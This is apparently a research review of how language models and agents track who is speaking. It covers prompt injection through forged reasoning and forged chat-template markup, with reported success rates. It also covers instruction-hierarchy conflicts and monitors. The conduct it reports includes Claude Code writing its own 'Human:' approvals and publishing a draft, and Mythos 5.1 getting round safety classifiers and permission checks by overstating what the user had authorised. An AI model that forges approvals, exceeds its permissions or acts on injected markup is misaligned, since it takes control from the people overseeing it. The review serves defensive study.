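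Ye replied in online comments as charlescye. He agreed that the probe's directions are downstream of whatever the model uses to assign roles, and said that his team's early steering results had not proved robust. He argued that the paper claims role confusion causes injections, not that the probe's particular direction causes them. He compared the agent experiment to the instrumental variables method in economics, in which researchers vary something they can control to study the effect of something they can't. The team could not set the model's role representation directly, but it could change the template while keeping the command fixed.

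Ye then argues by elimination. Success can't have caused the score, because the researchers measured the score first. A hidden factor that caused both would have to vary with real role tags when the words stay the same, respond to false statements about the speaker, and influence whether the model complies. Ye says anything that does all three is the role itself or part of it.

This doesn't fully settle the question, because the method works only if a template affects success solely through the role. A template could raise the role score and also make the command stand out from the page, and the second effect could be the one that matters, even if it doesn't vary with real tags at all. The team's own regression is weak evidence for an effect of this kind. The declared role still predicted success after controlling for the user score, but an imperfect probe would produce the same pattern.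 Ye accepts that the experiment with reworded forgeries is harder to defend, because rewording changes many things at once.

Another paper may help explain why Mogford's steering failed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared many directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that classified best did not steer best. For sentiment, the directions that steered most strongly classified well but not best. In Gemma, the difference between the average activations of the two classes steered the model but hardly worked as a classifier. Weak steering along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that the property the probe detects has no effect.

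In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only about 10% of conflicts with the user. A probe on the last token before the answer predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side made which demand. Steering the model along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Steering with the average of four weaker probes, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

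That experiment covered one model and four simple conflicts, such as JSON against plain text. Its probe also detected which instruction the model was about to follow, not who had written it. But the experiment shows that a model can contain a usable signal about a conflict and still follow the user's instruction almost every time. Steering can also have the wrong effect, as in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), where it made models follow instructions more strongly regardless of which role had given them.

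Steering has since worked on gpt-oss-20b when the vector came from the agent experiment instead of the probe. The vector was the average difference between the activations of the same injected command when declared as user text and when declared as tool output. Adding it to commands declared as tool output raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%, much more than random vectors did. Subtracting it from commands declared as user text made almost every attack fail. This is the best evidence that the role representation, or something very close to it, affects what an agent does. The evidence covers only fake user commands, and nobody has yet found an equally clean vector for forged reasoning.

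### Forged markup

An attacker can imitate the layout of a message as well as its style. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested injections laid out like messages in a chat template, so that part of a tool result resembled a new message from a more privileged role. On AgentDojo, the forged layout raised the average success rate from 5.18% for plain-text injections to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of injections against agents, it raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%. A fake conversation in which the user appeared to agree to the action raised the InjecAgent figure to 52.33%.

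The forgery works because the model responds to markup, which at first seems to contradict the idea that models ignore tags. It worked better the more closely the imitation matched the model's own template. On InjecAgent, imitating the model's own markup barely raised the attack success rate for Grok-2 (from 16.5% to 17.7%), whose template has only light separators between roles. For GLM-4.5, whose template has explicit separators, the rate rose from 0% to 57%, while markup from other models' templates never raised it above 0.3%.

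One would expect such a sharp difference if the software had converted the typed markers into real special tokens. The fault would then lie in tokenization, because no model can tell such a forgery from a genuine message.

Other results suggest that many models respond to text that merely looks like a message boundary. Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in the markup, which should have broken many of the markers, but the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models tested. Templates from open models also worked on some closed models, whose real markers are not public. With gpt-oss's template, the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%, though templates from other models made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

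*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) connects these findings by distinguishing two ways a model can identify a role. It can use content, since a short request probably comes from a user and a block of JSON from a tool, or structure, meaning the tokens around a message. The only safe structural rule is to rely on the special tokens alone. A model that instead looks for the nearest role name that seems to start a message is relying on structure that anyone can supply. The paper found that fake content combined with fake structure generally fooled the models.

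### Recognising attacks without tracking roles

A model can resist an attack without identifying where the text came from. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways to resist. With *role perception*, the model identifies a command as part of a tool result and ignores it however it is worded. With *attack memorisation*, it refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. Role perception should carry over to new attacks, while memorisation can fail when somebody finds a new wording. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on memorisation, which would explain why the models score well on fixed benchmarks but fail against attackers who adapt.

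Models have improved since the original experiments. Ye and colleagues say in their write-up, last updated in June 2026, that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. But the models seem to do this by learning to doubt reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which is still a judgement about style. In *When Context Gets Root*, published in August 2026, He, Chen and colleagues report that forged reasoning and forged chat markup in a project file achieved none of 13 attack goals on five of the six coding agents they tested.

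These results weaken any claim that imitating a role is enough to defeat a current agent. They are weaker evidence of how the agents resist, because both forgeries had been public for months and developers could have trained against them. The agents may track roles, or they may only have learned to resist these particular forgeries. The table shows how the two explanations differ in their predictions for other inputs, assuming that a model which tracks roles also respects their privilege.

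| Input | Model that tracks roles | Model that recognises attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless but irrelevant instruction in a web page | ignores it | tends to follow it |
| A new kind of attack in a web page | ignores it | may follow it |
| A permitted request from the user that sounds like an attack | carries it out | may refuse |
| A perfect imitation of the model's reasoning in a web page | treats it as web text | may rely on it |
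| The model's real reasoning, reworded in an unfamiliar style | relies on it | may reject it |

Harmless instructions make the cleanest test because there is no attack to recognise, which is why Zverev and colleagues' SEP dataset uses them. Requests that sound forbidden but aren't, like those in IH-Challenge, catch the opposite error of refusing a permitted request because of its wording. A model that passes both kinds of test is not relying on suspicious wording alone, although it could have learned other shortcuts, such as going by the text's position.

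The last row of the table has a drawback beyond security. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks teaches models to trust their own reasoning less and to give less weight to roles in general. His evidence is anecdotal. Models that are good at noticing when someone has tampered with their earlier words also seem good at resisting injections. If he is right, such a model's written reasoning would be a poorer guide to what it will do, and so less useful to people who read it to supervise the model.

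Researchers could help settle the matter by using probes after a round of training to measure whether user-style text inside tool tags still gets a high user score. If attacks fail more often but the score doesn't change, the model has probably learned to recognise the attacks. A lower score would be more encouraging, but still only a correlation. The researchers would also need to change the source signal inside the model while keeping the words fixed, as Zverev and colleagues did when they removed ASIDE's rotation from selected tokens. They would then need to check that the model's behaviour changed with the signal.

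## How much the role decides when instructions conflict

A model can know who wrote each message and still follow the wrong one. Instructions can conflict without any forgery or attack, as when an operator asks for long answers and a user asks for short ones. Under the instruction hierarchy, the model should follow the operator, whose role has priority over the user's.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024's models, the message role often didn't decide which of two conflicting instructions the model followed. The study combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. Each pair was tested with one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, then with the two swapped, which made 1,200 prompts. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a single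 rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing opposed it. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message's rule on average 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model.

All six models were biased towards lower case over capitals and tended to leave out the keywords in dispute. Stating the priority in words helped far more than the role did. When Geng and colleagues numbered the two rules and stated which should take priority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20.3% to 76.8%, and it was just as high (77.7%) when that statement came in the user message. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus swayed models more than system and user roles did.

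These results don't show why the system message lost. It always came first, while the user's rule came later, in the same message as the task. Role, order and closeness to the task could each explain the outcome.

### The same instruction from five sources

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these causes with a benchmark called WhoWins. It keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only its position, its message role and its label. A label is a line of ordinary text that names the source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment".

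In one trial, the task is to write the response body for a web service's /accounts endpoint. Five sources each specify a different style for the field names.

| Order | Source | Message role | Style requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's policy | system | camelCase |
| 2 | Repository configuration | system (same message) | PascalCase |
| 3 | User | user | kebab-case |
| 4 | Result of reading a configuration file | tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
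| 5 | The task itself | user | none |
| 6 | Agent's saved note from an earlier session | user | snake_case |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, read the configuration file again and then wrote its field names in SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE. It followed the instruction in the tool result, although the hierarchy ranks tool results last. But the second reading had repeated that instruction, so it was also the most recent one when the model answered. A single reply can't show whether role or recency mattered, so WhoWins rotates the options among the sources and repeats each trial.

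The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, and none of the conflicts in them involves an attack. The scenarios cover output formats, which tool to call first, where to write a file, the order of three steps, and whether to refuse a restricted action. Claude agents wrote them and were told not to make any option the sensible choice on its merits. The researchers reviewed every batch.

Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families: Qwen 3, the newer Qwen 3.5, and gpt-oss. They ran each of the 12 Qwen models with reasoning off and on. The two gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 configurations in total. Code scored all 1,887,356 replies. Unless stated otherwise, the win rates below count only replies that chose an option requested by exactly one source.

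### Order within and between messages

When two conflicting lines shared one message, the model followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time across all configurations. When the same lines were in separate messages, it followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, the rate fell from 86% to 25%. Both lines, the user's request and a saved note, had the user role throughout, so the role can't explain the change.

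Preferring later messages is sometimes reasonable, since people often correct themselves and a model should usually follow a user's latest request. A line that follows the task may look like an amendment to it. Consistent with this, the later line's advantage on Qwen 3 was 17 to 29 percentage points smaller when both lines came before the task.

An operator's rule, though, should hold against later messages from less privileged sources. In the Qwen models it usually didn't.

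| Family | Later line wins among user, tool and saved note | Operator's rule wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

When an early instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note conflicted with a later one, Qwen 3 followed the early one 11% to 31% of the time. It followed the operator's early rule even less often, so the system role gave that rule no visible protection.

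The gpt-oss figures look much better partly because they exclude the 18% to 23% of usable replies in which the models took no action, most often because they asked for missing content. If those replies are counted as following no source, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's rule 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. The larger model still beat Qwen3.5-122B, which is of similar size and scored about 30% on the same count. The smaller model did no better than the best Qwen model. But asking a question is very different from obeying the wrong source, so the figures that exclude these replies are a fair guide to what gpt-oss does when it acts.

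A system rule can weaken as more conversation separates it from a conflicting request, even when the roles stay the same. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh gave Google's Gemma-4-31B a system message that required English and ended the conversation with a request for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange came between the two instructions, and never when there were eight.

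### One rule as a system message and as user text

To measure the effect of the role itself, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's rule either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or as the same labelled text in a user message. They placed it before or after the opposing line, with the task always last. The table shows how often the operator's rule won in three of the configurations.

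| Model | System role, first | User text, first | System role, last | User text, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 9.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9% | 67.9% | 87.6% | 54.2% |

Let $s$ be the win rate with the system role and $u$ the rate as labelled user text. The average effects of the role and of coming last are then

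$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{\text{first}} - u_{\text{first}}) + (s_{\text{last}} - u_{\text{last}})\big]$$

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{\text{last}} - s_{\text{first}}) + (u_{\text{last}} - u_{\text{first}})\big]$$

For gpt-oss-120b, $R$ is about +20 points and $P$ is close to zero. For Qwen3-14B, $R$ is about −1 and $P$ about +39, so order matters far more than role. For Qwen3-8B, $R$ is about −22, so the model followed the operator's rule less often when it was in the system role.

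That last result is common, but it depends on the task. The next table covers cases where the rule came first. It gives the operator's win rate with the system role minus its win rate as user text, in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool or writing a file | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 to −11 |
| Output format | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |
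| Ordering steps or refusing an action | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |

In tool and file-writing tasks, the system role did worse in all 26 configurations. This is a problem for developers because tool calls are an agent's most consequential actions, and developers usually put the rules for them in a system message.

However, the placement of tool definitions confounds this comparison. All three chat formats put them in the system or developer turn, so a rule with the real system role sits beside them, while the labelled user text comes after them. The model might overlook a short rule next to a list of tools, whatever the rule's role. The drop disappears on format tasks, which offer none of the tools that the other tasks need, and this supports the explanation. But ordering and refusal tasks do come with tools, and gpt-oss gained 19 to 26 points on them from the real role, so the tool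 definitions can't fully explain the results, at least for gpt-oss. Adding unused tools to the format tasks would be a simple check.

Most instructions in WhoWins are also a single short line, which may overstate the role's effect. When WhoWins placed the instructions for 50 tool and file-writing scenarios inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the operator's win rate fell from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen, it rose in some cases and fell in others.

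A developer might respond by repeating the policy near the end of the conversation. Sending the policy after the competing instruction raised its win rate by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. Even so, it won a majority in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Web pages and tool results also tend to arrive late, so a model that gives late text more weight also gives more weight to injections in them.

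### More sources than roles

Most tests of the hierarchy set two instructions against each other, but an agent may face three or more at once. Laddha and colleagues show that results for pairs don't determine which instruction wins a larger conflict. This can happen if a model's order of preference among three instructions varies from reply to reply.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
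| Prefers B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| Prefers C, then B, then A | 30% | 0% |
| Prefers C, then A, then B | 0% | 30% |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| Most frequent winner among all three | A (50%) | B (50%) |

Every pairwise result is the same in both cases, but the most frequent winner differs. Testing only two instructions at a time therefore can't distinguish the cases, however large the sample of replies.

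The researchers then used the results from pairs of sources to try to predict the outcomes of conflicts among three and five sources. Including the task's position improved the predictions in every configuration. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved predictions based on order in both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. In the newer families, the source therefore has some effect beyond its position in the order.

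Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that there are too few roles. Models are trained with a fixed set of levels, usually fewer than five, and all instructions in the same type of message rank equally. In a group chat, an administrator, a moderator and an ordinary member all have the user role. A coding agent may read several layers of project instructions, and a research agent may consult sources that deserve different amounts of trust, but the system, user and tool roles can't express these differences.

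One proposal is to declare privilege in the prompt. The harness wraps each instruction in a text tag with a number. Under a general rule given at the start, the instruction with the lower number wins when two conflict. If the numbers are equal, the later instruction wins. An alternative version gives priority to the higher number and allows any value, so a developer can insert a new level between two existing ones. The numbers are not tied to roles, and one message can contain instructions at many levels.

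To test this, the team built 853 tasks, about half of them in coding. Each coding task has 12 style instructions in four groups. One group might ask for two-space, four-space and tab indentation, each at a different priority level. The model has to write working code that obeys the top-ranked instruction in every group.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. The scoring makes this contrast look starker than it is, because a task counts as passed only if the model gets everything right. The coding tasks have about six winning style rules each, and a model that followed each rule 87% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six only 43% of the time ($0.87^6$).

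Accuracy also fell as the number of levels rose. Zhang and colleagues compared coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels, keeping the number of winning rules fixed. From 6 to 12 levels, accuracy fell by between 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). But the number of conflicts also rose, from none at 6 levels, where a model could ignore the levels altogether, to four at 8 levels and up to 11 at 12 levels. The fall may therefore come from having more conflicts to resolve or more instructions to read, rather than from the number of levels. A cleaner experiment would keep the instructions and conflicts fixed and change only how many distinct levels the tags use.

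More reasoning helped a good deal. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort. WhoWins found the same in a simpler test of two tagged instructions, where reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 76% to 95%. However, across all usable replies, the best model in that study followed the declared order 87% of the time.

The models also responded to details that should make no difference. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order, between 4% and 17% of results flipped from pass to fail or from fail to pass, depending on the model. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

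Numbered tags give a developer levels that no chat template offers, but they are ordinary text, so anyone can forge them, just as anyone can type a false sender's name. The benchmark assumes that a trusted party assigns the numbers. In a real agent, the harness would have to remove any tags from web pages and user messages before adding its own, or an attacker could claim the top level. Zhang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

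### Noticing a conflict and failing anyway

Kariyappa and Suh divide the handling of conflicting instructions into three steps to find where models go wrong. The model must identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict between them, and carry out the result in its reply.

The study used existing test conversations in which a user message conflicts with the system message, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. Each of these three lengths had 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping a code secret. When a reply broke the rule in the system message, a judging model read the tested model's written reasoning and recorded the earliest step that failed.

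The step at which the models failed varied. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B usually found both formatting rules but chose the wrong one. In longer conversations, it more often left the system's rule out of its reasoning. On safety conflicts, it mostly chose wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose correctly and then failed to carry out its decision. In one safety test, a user asked for pseudocode describing the system message, which contained a secret code. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the pseudocode.

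These categories are approximate, because written reasoning isn't a complete record of what a model computes. But the Gemma test with English and French supports the same conclusion without relying on written reasoning. At the length where the model never kept to English, it still answered almost perfectly when asked whether the user's latest message conflicted with the system's rule, so it had the information but didn't act on it.

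That gap suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask the model to check for conflicts. Kariyappa and Suh tried this in two ways. In the first, a second run of the same model checked the conversation while the main run was answering, and restarted the answer with a warning if it found a conflict. In the second, the model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if necessary. The draft review cut failures on formatting conflicts by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On requests with no conflict, it raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

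An attacker who adapted was harder to stop. The parallel check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. In almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had raised a warning but the model broke the rule anyway.

Users seldom learn that a conflict existed. In WhoWins, at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the disagreement or hedged. A developer can't tell from a fluent answer that the model dropped the operator's rule.

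### The missing test on closed models

The clearest evidence on roles comes from open-weight models, and it may not carry over to the closed models that most products use. Vendors of hosted models can add system text and process the input in ways that outsiders can't see, and they also train their models differently. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritise system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, and the gpt-oss models kept the operator's rule more often than the Qwen models did. If that training is the reason, closed models that get more of it, for example from IH-Challenge, could do better still. But the study included only two gpt-oss models, and their chat format also differs from Qwen's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

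Existing tests of closed models leave the same doubt as *Control Illusion*. Zhang and colleagues put all the conflicting instructions in one message, so their results concern tags, not roles. Kariyappa and Suh always placed the system's rule first and the user's last. Good results on one kind of conflict also may not extend to another. Laddha and colleagues cite IH-Benchmark, a 2026 study of 37 model variants, in which strong obedience to the system over the user didn't predict resistance to instructions in tool results.

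Running the four-way comparison of role and position on current closed models would settle the question. At WhoWins's scale, this would take 12,960 replies per configuration, which is affordable. Since Anthropic accepts mid-conversation system messages, an outside team could test a late system rule as well as an early one. The team should run each conflict with and without unused tool definitions, and with the rules both on their own and inside realistic prompts. It should also count questions and refusals separately, so that they aren't mistaken for obedience or disobedience.

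If the role determines which instruction the model follows, the model should follow the operator's rule nearly every time when it is in the system message, wherever it appears in the order, and much less often when it is labelled user text. If the model follows the rule equally often in both forms, it is relying on the label's wording or the order of the instructions. Vendors, unlike outsiders, could also repeat the test without their hidden system text, which would show how much of the result comes from the model itself.

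## Models that lose track of which side is theirs

Speaker confusion can occur with a single user and no attacker. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five typos. It then wrote that they were all intentional, wrote an instruction to deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that the instruction had come from him.

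In his other example, the confusion did no harm. After an incomplete search for cheap flights, the agent asked whether to try the missing routes again, then answered as if it were the user. It thanked itself, picked out a good fare and promised that "I" would check the other routes by hand.

Dwyer's follow-up that April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collected similar cases from other people. In one, Claude gave an order to tear down an H100 (an expensive AI chip) and then claimed the user had given it. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's version history) and took its own reply as approval.

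Two other users left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor training runs. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and acted on it, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A third user interrupted the agent just after it had approved its own request to commit. When the user said that nobody had typed the approval, the agent agreed to disregard it.

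All of this evidence is anecdotal. People notice such errors mostly when the agent does something alarming, and the reports don't include the number of sessions without errors. Dwyer saw several cases in one day and then none for months. Some of his readers thought the problem appeared mainly in very long conversations, but offered no systematic test.

### Two places where the fault could lie

Dwyer first blamed the harness, Claude Code, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's. That would explain why the model so confidently attributed the text to him. If so, the harness would be copying the model's text into the next request as a user message, and no amount of training would help the model detect the error.

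The alternative is that the model writes the user's part itself:

1. The model ends a message with a question, such as whether to commit its work.
2. It should now write the token that ends its turn. Instead it continues, and a likely continuation of a question to the user is the user's answer.
3. It writes that answer as ordinary text, sometimes with "Human:" in front. The harness receives no end token, so it lets the model go on and stores everything under the assistant role.
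4. The model takes the answer into account in what it writes next. The answer sounds like a user, which can outweigh the assistant tag if models identify speakers by style, as the role probes suggest. The model treats it as approval.

The wording of Dwyer's examples suggests that the confusion came at least partly from the model. In these lines, unlike in typical reasoning, the model thanked the agent and made plans in the user's name. Mislabelling alone wouldn't explain why it wrote them. A harness could misfile a message that a model wrote in a user's voice to give a subagent a task, but a promise to check flights by hand makes little sense as that kind of message.

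A raw log of what the harness sends and receives would show which explanation is right.

| Fault | Model's response | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| Harness relabels the model's text | contains the approval | has the approval in a user message |
| Harness adds its own text as the user's | doesn't contain the text | has the text in a user message |
| Model writes the user's reply | contains the approval | has the approval in an assistant message |

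In a mixed case, the model might write the real boundary tokens of a user message, and the software that should stop it there might fail. Only a log of the tokens themselves would reliably reveal that.

Dwyer's screenshots show the words but not the role each message had in the next request. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a setting, added in April, that logs full requests and responses, so users can now check for the faults in the table.

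Without such a log, symptoms can suggest the wrong cause. When people complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive, Anthropic traced the problem to a bug in the software that managed the model's context. The bug kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from later requests, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its choices.

One incident in May 2026 involved both the harness and the model. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was running Claude Opus 4.7 when a message choosing "option B" appeared, with a date and user tags. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if they had. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's support staff confirmed two bugs. Cursor sometimes sent the model a false notice that a finished reply had been interrupted, which made it continue. The model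 also copied Cursor's user-message tags into its own output. Another thread, *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, confirms that the false notice could start a new turn by itself.

Cursor later said that these false notices should be much less common in current versions, but that it was still tracking the fake user messages. This would make sense if the notices were an ordinary software bug and the fake messages came partly from the model, though Cursor also blamed its own failure to escape the tags.

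Some of Dwyer's readers reported similar errors when using ChatGPT's website, and a user in Google's forum thread *Bug Loop with Gemini Model* reported that Gemini repeatedly answered its own messages. Neither account establishes the cause.

### Keeping approval out of the text

Anthropic's closest thing to an explanation is a line in its release notes. In July 2026, it changed the notices that tell Claude Code a background task has finished. They now state that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

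This fits several of the reports. One user whose agent approved its own commit said that background commands had finished between the question and the answer. The user who interrupted a similar commit had just received a notice that a subagent was done. Monitoring loops also restart the model repeatedly with nobody present. The harness may therefore have contributed by running the model again while the question was still unanswered, and the model by supplying the answer itself.

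The new sentence in the notices helps only if the model takes it into account, but a software check doesn't depend on that. When the model asks to deploy something, the harness can hold the tool call, show the user a prompt, and run the call only after the user clicks or presses a key in response. If the model writes "yes, go ahead", that text can't release the call.

Such a check would have kept Dwyer's draft from being published, but he had turned permission prompts off. He argued that criticism of this choice missed the point, because after months of use he had a feel for the agent's usual mistakes and knew when to watch it closely. His complaint about the agent is fair, but an error that gets past an experienced user is also a good reason to keep the check.

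The software must also record correctly where an approval came from. Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as if the user had typed them. In June, Anthropic reclassified them as task notifications so that they could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, which lets many actions run without asking the user.

Anthropic later closed other gaps. In July, it stopped question dialogs from continuing by default when nobody answered. In November, it stopped scripts that run after a tool call from replacing the user's answer to a question in its Cowork cloud sessions (Anthropic, 2026). *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of 58 releases from May to July, describes the principle behind many of these changes, which is that a message may assign work without counting as the user's approval.

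Approval checks can't catch everything, though, because an agent that tells itself to give up on a flight search or change how it monitors a training run may never request an action that needs approval.

Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each model, cover related behaviour. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an earlier card, defines input hallucinations as claiming to have tools that weren't provided or inventing the content of missing inputs, which is different from writing the user's next message.

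Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with some in which the model launched subagents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The figure doesn't measure how often the model wrote its own approvals, because a model can exaggerate its authority without inventing a message from the user.

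### When two agents talk to each other

The usual message format is designed for one model and one user. When two agents talk, each receives its own earlier messages under the assistant role and the other agent's under the user role, so each sees the other as its user. If a hotel's agent offers a customer's agent a room for $140, the offer is an assistant message in the hotel agent's input and a user message in the customer agent's.

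This suits the hotel's agent, since models learn to serve users. For the customer's agent, though, the "user" is a business trying to sell it something, and the person the agent represents may appear only in its system message.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce had a customer's agent negotiate with a seller's agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and the two shared only their messages. The team paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations, including some medical consultations. GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for *echoing*, in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's.

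In one example, a hotel's agent confirmed a reservation. The customer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied by confirming the same reservation and saying that "we" looked forward to welcoming the guest.

The table shows how much the rates varied across the three kinds of sale, and when echoing began on average.

| Customer agent's model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|---|
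| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% | about 3 or 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% | about 3 or 4 |

These models now have successors, but neither size nor reasoning alone solved the problem among them. Two open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, echoed 11.5% and 9.1% of the time, less than many larger models. Models with reasoning turned on averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% without it, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. In the medical consultations, most models echoed less or not at all, but the smaller Llama model's rate rose to 30%.

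Across all models, the first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, and echoing became more likely as conversations went on. But length may not be the cause. Many conversations ended within 10 turns, and in two of the published hotel examples the echo came as the agents were settling or confirming the booking, when both sides have reason to repeat the same details. Longer negotiations that don't reach a deal would help separate the effect of length from the effect of closing a deal.

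The exact rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but on another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% and GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%.

Echoing doesn't always lead to a worse deal. In one negotiation, a car dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent, now talking like a salesperson, offered to include the camera for $35,000 in total, and the dealer's agent accepted. The customer saved $1,000, but a confused agent could just as easily give money away.

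Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training in which the model usually acts for a business and a human is the customer. One customer's agent referred to the hotel's agent as "the user" in its reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the team used only three seller configurations and chose them partly for their low echoing rates.

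An agent that echoes may still attribute each message to the right speaker but reply in the wrong role, so echoing isn't always speaker confusion in the strict sense. But it shows that an agent can lose track of its side even when there is no attacker and its own messages are correctly labelled.

### Reminding agents who they are

Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations, even when a clearer prompt told the customer's agent to represent only the customer's interests.

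Structured responses worked much better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to contain two fields, a short description of the agent's role and the message itself, and passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. A likely reason is that the model states its role immediately before writing the message. The team didn't test structured responses on Gemini 2.5, which had trouble combining them with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate, 70%, so comparing that figure with 9% overstates the benefit.

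A different kind of reminder often made the agents more confused about their roles. Every few turns, the software added a statement of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's last message in the stored history. Because this text was under the assistant role, the model began to write similar statements in its replies, where its partner could read them.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed how the software stores and labels the conversation. Their system simulates a client talking to an adviser. It records the real speaker $s$ of every message and converts that name into a label for whichever agent $i$ is about to reply:

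$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{if } s \neq i \end{cases}$$

The words and their order stay the same. When there are more agents, the software can give each partner its own label, which isn't possible with a single user role.

The researchers compared this method with a standard role-labelled history, using 50 invented clients and three conversations for each. With the new labels, the clients' answers to questions about their concerns and emotions drifted less from their original personas on all three models tested. Human reviewers found no echoing.

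The word "partner" may not have caused the gain. With two agents, SELF and PARTNER carry the same information as assistant and user, provided the software assigns those roles separately for each agent. If the standard history gave both agents the same fixed labels, one of them would have seen its own words labelled as the user's, and the gain might come from correcting that error. Comparing the new labels with correctly assigned user and assistant roles would settle this.

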